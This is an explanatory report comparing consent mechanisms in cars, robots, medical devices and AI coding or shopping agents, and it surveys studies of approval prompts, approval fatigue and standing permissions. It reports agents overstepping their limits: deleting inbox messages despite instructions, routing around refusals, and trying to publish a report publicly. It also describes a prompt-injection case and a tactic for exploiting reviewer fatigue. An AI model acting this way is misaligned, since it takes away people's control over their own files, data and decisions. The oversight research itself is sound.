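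Most owners in every group believed their system was cooperative, including those whose system would switch off. The survey is suggestive at most, because it recorded what people said they would do, and buyers of different makes may differ in other ways.

A car can also infer that the driver wants to change lanes, without a separate trigger. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System*, trained a neural network to predict from three seconds of head movement, steering, speed and position data whether the car would cross a lane boundary in the next three seconds. It was right 94.8 per cent of the time, although the test drivers seem to have come from the same small group as the training data. If the network predicts a lane change, the steering wheel starts to guide the driver across.

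The driver doesn't have to press anything, but if the system activates by mistake, it pulls on the wheel and the driver has to pull back. Once the system detects the disagreement, its torque falls to half after one second and to almost nothing half a second later. The system then plans a path in the current lane again. In a simulator, it supported quick, stable lane changes and reduced the risk of drifting out of the lane.

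### Controls that must stay held

One flick of the indicator can authorise a manoeuvre that lasts several seconds. A held control authorises an action only while the person keeps holding it. Brake assist similarly ends when the driver lifts their foot off the pedal. An AI agent, however, usually keeps going after a click until someone interrupts it.

In remote-controlled parking, the driver stands outside the car and holds a button on a key or phone while the car steers itself into a space. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, requires the car to stop immediately if the driver releases the button, the signal drops out, or the control is more than 6 metres from the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a change for cars that are towing took effect in January 2025, because a driver watching from behind a trailer may have to stand further away.

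The range limit helps to ensure that the driver can see what the car's sensors may miss, such as a low post or a child about to run across, but it cannot ensure that the driver looks. A driver can hold the button down while reading a message, so holding it proves that the driver is present and willing but not that they are watching.

Releasing a held control can mean "stop" only where stopping is safe. At 10 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in less than a metre, and a stationary car in a car park endangers hardly anyone. On a motorway, a car that stopped whenever its driver's grip slipped would be dangerous, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

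Technicians who program industrial robots often stand within reach of the robot's arm, holding a portable control unit with an enabling switch. The switch can be released, half pressed or fully pressed, and the robot can move only while the technician holds it half pressed. To move the robot, the technician must also give a separate movement command.

The switch stops the robot when it is either released or squeezed hard, because some frightened people drop what they are holding and others clench their fist. With an ordinary hold-to-run button, letting go would stop the robot, but clenching would keep it moving, perhaps into the person who was trying to stop it. A muscle spasm from an electric shock would have the same effect. The middle position takes a moderate, controlled grip, which neither reflex produces.

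After a full squeeze, the switch stays off as the fingers relax through the middle position. To re-enable the robot, the technician has to let go completely and then press halfway again. Otherwise, the robot could move again just as a shaken technician loosened their grip.

The international robot safety standard, ISO 10218-1, requires a three-position device for this work and limits the arm to 250 mm per second in the reduced-speed manual mode. The speed limit is needed because the switch cannot stop the arm until the technician reacts. If the technician takes half a second to react, the arm moves up to 125 mm before the switch changes position, and a little further while it brakes.

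A false stop delays work by a few seconds, while a missed one can crush a hand, so designers can treat every doubtful signal as a refusal. The switch still can't detect whether the technician is watching the arm.

### The button on a defibrillator

With an automated external defibrillator, stopping can be as dangerous as acting. The device treats cardiac arrest in public places, often in the hands of a person who has never used one. A semi-automatic model works as follows:

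1. The rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest.
2. The device tells everyone to stand clear and analyses the heart's electrical rhythm through the pads.
3. If it finds a rhythm that a shock could correct, it charges itself and tells the rescuer to press a button.
4. The rescuer checks that nobody is touching the patient, and presses.
5. The device delivers the shock and tells the rescuer to resume chest compressions.

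If the heart rhythm would not respond to a shock, the device does not charge and pressing the button does nothing. The rescuer therefore can't give a needless shock by mistake, and needs no medical knowledge to press the button correctly. The device also sets the energy, so the rescuer decides only whether and when to give the shock.

The rescuer can check whether another person is touching the patient, which the rhythm analysis does not show. A bystander may be holding the patient's hand, or a second rescuer may still be leaning on the chest. The press takes no skill and carries a single bit, but it is a useful trigger in principle because it gives the machine this missing information when it matters.

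Fully automatic models have no shock button. They make the same analysis, warn people to stand clear and deliver the shock without further input. This prevents a missed shock when a nervous rescuer fails to find or press the button, but nobody confirms that the patient is clear.

Simulations on manikins have not shown more accidents with fully automatic defibrillators than with semi-automatic ones. In *A study comparing the usability of fully automatic versus semi-automatic defibrillation by untrained nursing students*, Monsieurs and colleagues (2005) found that students made fewer safety errors with the fully automatic model. Hosmans and colleagues (2008) added a bystander in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation by untrained lay rescuers in the presence of a bystander* and found that removing the shock button did not compromise safety.

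A possible explanation is that the button draws the rescuer's attention and brings them closer to the patient, while a device about to fire by itself gives everyone a reason to move back. Because the experiments used manikins, they can't show how often people would get hurt in a real arrest, with relatives in the room. But they do weaken the case for the button as a safeguard among untrained users. The rescuer can notice something the machine can't detect, but the button helps only if the rescuer looks before pressing it.

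### Announcing a meal

People with type 1 diabetes have a similar advantage over their insulin pumps, because they know they are about to eat. With most automated pumps, the user counts the grams of carbohydrate in a meal and enters the number, and the pump calculates a dose using settings a clinician has chosen. With the iLet, made by the American company Beta Bionics, the user only picks the meal, such as breakfast or lunch, and says whether it is the usual size, larger or smaller.

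The user cannot choose a particular dose, so the pump has complete control of the gain. It starts from the user's body weight and adapts to how their glucose changed after earlier meals of the same kind. It gives about three-quarters of the estimated meal insulin at once and adjusts the rest every five minutes, using readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. "Usual lunch" can therefore produce different doses in two people, and in the same person a month apart.

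*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, reports the main test. Researchers assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet and 107 to continue their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of blood glucose over the preceding months, had fallen from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the iLet and stayed at 7.7 per cent with usual care. The iLet group also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range.

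Time at dangerously low glucose did not differ. Severe low-glucose episodes were more frequent with the iLet, at 17.7 per 100 person-years against 10.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. Thirteen weeks is too short to measure such rare events well.

In *The Insulin-Only Bionic Pancreas Pivotal Trial Extension Study* (2022), 90 people from the usual-care group then switched to the iLet for 13 weeks, and their average HbA1c fell from 7.7 to 7.1 per cent. The extension had no control group, but its result agrees with the first result.

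The trial compared the whole device with usual care, so it doesn't isolate the effect of announcing meals roughly. Petrovski and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly, with another pump, in *Simplified Meal Announcement Versus Precise Carbohydrate Counting in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes*. For 12 weeks, 34 adolescents either counted carbohydrates or chose among preset meal sizes. Those who counted spent 80.3 per cent of the time in the target glucose range, and those who used the preset sizes spent 73.5 per cent, a difference of about 1.6 hours a day. Both groups exceeded the usual goal of 70 per cent. Preset sizes may still be the better choice for someone who finds counting a burden or does it badly.

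Leaving out the meal announcement altogether worsens glucose control more, because injected insulin acts slowly. If the pump waits until the sensor shows a rise, the food is already raising blood glucose while the new insulin has barely begun to work. Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested a pump without meal announcements in 26 adults whose diabetes was poorly controlled. Participants spent 50 per cent of the time in the target range, compared with 36 per cent using their usual pump and a sensor. The automation helped them but left them well short of the goal for time in range.

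Beta Bionics also tells users not to announce a meal more than about half an hour after they start eating, because by then the pump has begun to treat the rise in glucose, and a meal dose on top could push glucose too low. The user cannot take back an announcement by letting go. If a person announces lunch and then doesn't eat it, the pump can hold back further insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, so the person may have to eat sugar to offset it.

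## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

A pump user who announces a meal gives a rough signal, and the machine then works out the exact dose. An approval prompt reverses that order. The agent first works out an exact command, and the person says yes or no before it runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that 15 of 21 agent systems ask for approval this way while the agent works.

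### From an instruction to a running command

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user wanted to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file one folder above the project. The request goes through these steps:

1. The user types the instruction in a single line.
2. The model writes a command. Here it is a script that checks that the file exists, replaces the word, and then searches the file for both words.
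3. The software around the model decides whether to ask. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files they can reach, and asks the user only when a command has to run outside it.
4. The prompt displays the script and asks whether to run it. One possible answer also permits later uses of the same editing command.
5. The user answers.
6. If the answer is yes, the software runs the script with the user's own access rights.

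The script changes one line of the file. The prompt doesn't display that change, so the user has to work it out from the code.

A session can go through these steps hundreds of times. In Claude Code, rules can forbid a tool, allow it, or require the software to ask the user every time, and the software checks the forbidding rules first. Anthropic stresses that the software, not the model, enforces these rules. The software does not enforce instructions typed to the agent in the same way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

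The agent chooses the action and much of what the person sees about it. The model wrapped a one-word replacement in a script with error handling. It could delete a file with a familiar command or with a line of Python that fewer people would recognise, and it can add an explanation of why the step is safe. Anthropic withholds the model's explanations from the automated check that can stand in for a human reviewer, because a persuasive explanation could lead the check to a bad decision. Human reviewers don't have this protection. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that agents control how their work is presented to a user who is trying to get a job done and supervise at the same time.

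Refusing also has limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a programmer who had turned down several of Codex's requests. Eventually the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Refusing a request stops only that command, but the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. Claude Code lets users attach a note to most answers, so they can say whether they are refusing the command or the approach.

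### The 1,053-tester experiment

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested its automated check on the same commands.

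Anthropic reports the totals and the two counts where only one side stopped the command. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little even as a backup to the automated check. They stopped six of the 116 commands it missed, or about one in 20.

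Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval prompts. Part of the drop in refusals may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly see more prompts. Fatigue within the session can't explain why testers let through about 83 per cent of the commands near the start, and obscure wording can't either if the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic describes. Some testers may have already had a habit of clicking yes, while others may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

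The testers had no stake in the code, and a programmer whose own work is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic was also studying a change to its own product, and it published the results while announcing that the automated check would become the default on several plans. It didn't report a false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent alone isn't enough to judge how useful the check is.

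A comparison of real sessions, in which users were working on their own projects, partly answers the objection about stakes. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. But the comparison covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and people who choose different modes may give their agents different work.

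In March, Anthropic had written that for someone who reviews every action carefully, letting the check decide is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment suggests that few people review that carefully during routine work, but it did not test them on high-stakes changes.

### What an approval rate leaves out

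In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97 per cent. Anthropic interprets the later figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

But careful reviewers approve most commands too. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those would approve 99.5 per cent of prompts, and someone who never reads them would approve 100 per cent. Both rates are higher than the one Anthropic observed, because people also refuse commands for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a clumsy approach or a change of mind. A user could refuse 3 per cent of prompts for such reasons and still approve every harmful command. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent doesn't prove that users are growing careless either, since newer models may propose fewer commands that deserve a refusal. The contrast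 with plans is more informative, because the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes.

Programmers give mixed accounts of how carefully they review permission requests. Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey, in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

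Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns from past approvals. A user who clicked "allow" a hundred times may have considered each action, or may have been rushing to meet a deadline.

Developers who review code carefully don't reliably take the same care when an agent asks them to approve an action. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61 per cent, not significantly lower than the 67 per cent among the rest. Code review can't replace close review of actions, because a command may delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

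Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review the remaining requests less closely.

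Both surveys relied on volunteers' self-reports, so they are better evidence of who skims, and when, than of how many dangerous commands get approved.

### Too many prompts, or too little in them

An approval prompt can fail because the user has already seen hundreds of them, or because even a careful reader can't tell from it what the action will do. Zhong and colleagues found both problems in 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, often by switching on what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt gave too little information. These counts add up to 111, so six reports involved both.

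In many of the 80 cases, the person saw no prompt for the harmful action. Zhong and colleagues say people turn prompts off because of fatigue, since a single session can otherwise bring hundreds of them. Excessive prompting thus leads some people to keep answering without reading and others to turn the prompts off.

The uninformative prompts included long one-line commands that few people could follow, but short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a setup script called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe an ordinary command to build a project that includes a malicious component, which reads the user's private login key and changes the settings that run whenever a terminal opens. The prompt displays only the build command, so even a careful reader would not see either action.

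These reports can't show how common either failure is, because they came mostly from GitHub issues and social media, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model in 168 reports and to the surrounding software in 218, so the human reviewer was often the last of several defences to fail.

### Attention as a limited budget

If every question tires the reviewer, asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simulation. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run without a question, and the rest go to a human reviewer, who catches a dangerous one with probability

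r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the number they can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further one. After 65 requests, reliability reaches a floor of 20 per cent and stays there.

Turan ran this on 125 hand-labelled actions and varied the share that went to the reviewer. Dangerous actions can get through because the guard never asks about them or because the tired reviewer approves them:

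| Reviewer's capacity C | Safest share to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, asking about everything lets through more danger than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions.

An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by sending many harmless actions before a malicious one. If the guard flags 88 per cent of routine actions for approval and the attacker sends 50 of them first, the reviewer will already have answered 44 requests. The malicious action is then the 45th request, 20 past the reviewer's capacity of 25, and has a 40 per cent chance of approval. If the guard flags only 26 per cent of routine actions, the attacker needs to send about 100 before the reviewer begins to tire. This assumes that the guard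 still flags the malicious action at the lower rate.

No people took part in the study, and the benefit of asking less follows from its assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. The percentages also depend on the actions tested. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125, or 66 per cent, as needing approval or a block. In everyday coding, most commands are harmless, so the safest share to ask about would probably be much lower.

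The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous command matters more. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of them early in a session. If real users are similar, keeping sessions short would at best raise the share they catch from 5 per cent to 17. Saving users' attention is worthwhile, but they also need a reason to use it and something useful to read.

### Asking according to what can be undone

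An agent can save its user's attention by asking only about actions that could do lasting damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "Approval Gate" that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then runs those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would cause. Huang and Zhou proposed this design but did not test it on users.

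Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, in which a small model reviewed each pending action. The model automatically approved the 90 per cent that were routine and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. The person has a tenth as many actions to review, but never sees a dangerous one that the model misclassifies as routine.

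Sorting actions by reversibility matches how programmers already review them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the prompt should state whether the user can reverse an action and how.

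People's instincts about reversibility can mislead them, though. Nearly all the respondents (98.1 per cent) were more willing to grant read-only access. Restoring a deleted file from a backup may take a minute, but once an attacker has learned a password, nobody can undo that. A system that sorts actions by reversibility should therefore treat reading secrets as one of the riskiest things an agent can do.

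The system also has to determine what a command will do before sorting it. Many tools sort commands by their text, a practice Zhong and colleagues linked to 52 of their reports. A filter that blocks the usual deletion command can miss a Python script that deletes the same file.

Yan's experiment is a rare test of whether people make better decisions when they get fewer prompts. People without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group of 34 answered a prompt for every action. For another group of 44, a model allowed eight harmless actions, and participants answered prompts only for the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.

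People who saw 18 prompts blocked 59.6 per cent of the excessive actions, and those who saw ten blocked 53.9 per cent. Removing the routine prompts saved about 22 seconds per person but did not improve their decisions. People who wrote their own rules in advance blocked even fewer excessive actions, mostly because they approved them when the assistant asked.

Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about a programmer facing hundreds. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Nobody had asked the assistant to ring the airport to confirm the flight, but 88 per cent of the people who saw every prompt allowed the call, perhaps because it seemed helpful.

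### Showing what will happen

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what an approval prompt should contain. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

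Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts. The first briefly described the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth gave the same facts as the log but combined them into one statement of the consequence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

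| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

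Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, since it cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, the statement did no better than the log, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 for each.

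Half the requests these participants saw were unsafe, and they made only 12 decisions, so they had good reason to stay alert. A programmer, by contrast, may go weeks without seeing an unsafe request. The better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median times, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with stated consequences. Adding this detail to every prompt could hasten the fatigue it was meant to overcome, so detailed prompts make most sense for the few actions that need them.

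The consequence statement also has to be correct. Participants saw correct statements, but a deployed system has to identify each consequence itself. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. Any violation it missed would not appear in the prompt.

Wu and colleagues found a related pattern among working developers. Those who inspected diffs, which show line by line what changed in a file, less often skipped close review when approving four types of risky action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. The diffs may give them something concrete to check, or careful developers may simply check both diffs and risky actions.

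Zhong and colleagues went further and let the command run before asking the user. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, keeps every change in a holding area. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files it created, altered or deleted, and can go back to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either makes them permanent or discards them. YoloFS still asks before a program opens a sensitive file, because nobody can undo reading a secret.

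YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three stayed in the holding area. On 112 ordinary file tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate. Codex, which relies on its sandbox, also needed 0.4.

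This approach works only for effects the software can hold back. YoloFS covers files on the user's own machine, but not emails or payments. It also postpones the human decision to a single review at the end, which may cover hundreds of changes. In one of the three tasks the agent got wrong, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. No people took part in these tests, so they don't show whether a user reading the final list would have questioned the deletion.

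## Approving a plan, a standing rule or a budget

A person who is tired of approval prompts can give one approval that covers many actions. A programmer can approve an agent's whole plan before work starts, or let it run a type of command without asking again. A shopper can sign a spending limit and leave the agent to choose what to buy. The scope of consent is the set of actions that an instruction or approval covers. A single prompt covers one command that the person can read, while a plan, a rule or a budget includes actions the agent has not yet chosen. The person therefore has to predict what the agent might do, or watch it and step in.

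### How much work one instruction can start

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

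p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t the human time for the task, b the steepness of the curve and h the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. One instruction can therefore start more than three working days of skilled labour. If the instruction takes ten minutes to write, the agent does about 160 times as much work as the person put in. This ratio is roughly analogous to a brake's gain.

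The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put the figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours, and even 12 hours is more than a working day.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. According to METR, agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so someone supervising work that would take a person 27 hours may have only a few hours to follow it. METR's tasks also have precise instructions and clear measures of success, which everyday requests often lack. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable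 Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

Most people give their agents much shorter jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. The average was about eight when the user made most decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made most decisions about what to do.

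Expert users got 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices. Much of that gap comes from differences in their tasks. After adjusting for the type and value of the work and several other factors, Anthropic found that each step up a five-point scale of expertise came with 9 per cent more actions, or about 40 per cent more from bottom to top. The comparison is also partly circular, because a model rated expertise from the transcripts using signs such as precise directions. Still, it fits the idea that a person who puts more information into an instruction can safely leave more of the work to the machine.

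### Why people reject more plans than commands

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project and proposes a plan before it changes any files. The user can accept the plan, reject it or ask for changes. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, and takes this as evidence that users examine plans more closely.

One alternative explanation is that a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a user objects to 3 per cent of individual steps, and rejects any plan that contains at least one of them. If objections are independent, the chance of rejecting a plan with n steps is

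1 − 0.97ⁿ

This is 26 per cent for ten steps and 39 per cent for 16. A user who reads plans no more carefully than commands could therefore produce the same gap. People may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or unclear, which makes a first proposal more likely to be wrong. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried it out.

Greater attention probably explains part of the difference, since a session contains far fewer plans than permission requests. But tiredness can't explain all of it, because Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

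People may also be better able to judge a plan than a permission request. A shop owner who can't read Python may still know that a plan to delete old orders will ruin the tax records. Anthropic's session analysis divided decisions into planning, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Plans therefore cover choices that users mostly keep for themselves, while permission requests cover details they have already left to the agent.

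These figures can't show which explanation is right. Hiding harmful steps in some plans, as Anthropic did with individual commands, would test whether people notice more of them when reviewing a plan.

A person can approve a good plan without knowing how the agent will carry it out. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action, and the agent did something the programmer did not expect. Plans also rarely cover what to do when a step fails. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. Approval to "share the report with the team" would have covered the internal upload but not the attempt to publish the report.

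Accepting a plan can also widen what the user consents to. In Claude Code, a user can accept a plan and, with the same answer, let the agent edit files without asking about each edit. The user then has to judge whether the plan is sensible and predict whether the agent's edits will follow it.

### Rules that outlast the task

A standing rule permits a type of action whenever it comes up, including in tasks the user has not yet thought of. In Claude Code, permission to edit files ends with the session, but if a user chooses not to be asked again about a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), that choice applies permanently in that project. Users can also write rules by hand, such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any shell command that begins with the word "python".

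Although that rule names only one program, it allows almost anything the user could do on the same computer, unless something else restricts the agent. Python runs whatever code the agent gives it, and that code can delete a folder, read a password file or send data to a stranger.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that allows shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for programs like Python that are "essentially equivalent in practice", but does not specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost anything. If they are percentages of rule writers, about half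 did, or around 24 per cent of all active users.

Other users removed the prompts without writing a rule. About 62 per cent had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

These choices conflict with what programmers say they would allow. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7 per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 22.4 per cent refused any blanket permission. The survey and Anthropic's data cover different people, so they don't prove that anyone broke their own principles. But a programmer could easily do so by accident, by letting an agent use Python to run tests and forgetting that the same permission lets it read login keys.

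A narrower rule could name one script, one folder and an expiry date. It would expose the user to less risk but produce more approval prompts. Anthropic's automated check now suspends the broadest rules while it is on, but they apply again as soon as the user changes mode.

### Signing for a purchase in advance

A shopping agent needs a permission that a seller and a bank can check too. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. Its central documents are mandates, digital records that carry a cryptographic signature, so anyone who checks the signature can detect a later change. In the original version, a purchase in the user's absence works as follows:

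1. The user tells the agent what to buy and under what conditions.
2. The agent writes an Intent Mandate. This describes in plain language what the agent understood, and can list permitted sellers or products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry time.
3. The user reads the mandate and signs it.
4. The agent searches for a suitable offer. The seller prepares a cart with the exact items and price, and signs it as a commitment to sell on those terms.
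5. If the cart meets the conditions, the agent can go ahead without asking. A seller who is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.
6. A Payment Mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. They then decide whether to allow the payment.

If the user is present, they see the finished cart and sign a Cart Mandate for those items at that price. This resembles an approval prompt, though a shopping cart is easier to understand than a shell script. If the user is absent, the signature they gave earlier has to cover whatever the agent finds.

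Suppose a father wants to take his daughter to a concert, and tickets go on sale while he is asleep. He signs a mandate for two tickets at up to $150 each. The agent compares its purchase with his conditions:

| Condition in the mandate | What the agent buys | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets to Saturday's concert | Two tickets to Saturday's concert | Yes |
| No more than $150 each | $145 each | Yes |
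| Buy before noon on Friday | Bought at 9.02 on Friday | Yes |
| None about seating | Seats 14 rows apart | No condition to meet |

Every signature is valid and every condition is met, but the father would have refused the tickets because he wanted to sit with his daughter. The signed record proves what he authorised, but it doesn't include what he took for granted. He could add a condition that the seats be together, but he might forget to exclude seats behind a pillar. A sentence explaining who the tickets are for would help a capable agent choose well, although a program that only compares prices and dates could not check whether the agent had done so.

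The price limit still caps the size of a mistake, as an aircraft's hard limit does, in this case at $300 if the mandate covers a single purchase. Requiring refundable tickets would also make the mistake reversible. Asking him to confirm the final cart would prevent a false activation, because he could reject the bad seats, but it would risk a missed one, because the tickets might sell out before he woke up.

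### From approving to interrupting

A person who gives broad consent can still supervise by watching the agent and stopping it. Anthropic studied how Claude Code users do this in early 2026. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. After roughly 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns, where a turn is one instruction and the work that follows it.

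It makes sense that users who let the agent run more often also interrupt it more often, since they can no longer stop a bad action by refusing to approve it. Experienced users therefore haven't simply stopped supervising. But the study measured how often people interrupted, not whether they did so in time or caught the actions that mattered. At about ten actions per turn, interrupting 9 per cent of turns means roughly one interruption for every 110 actions.

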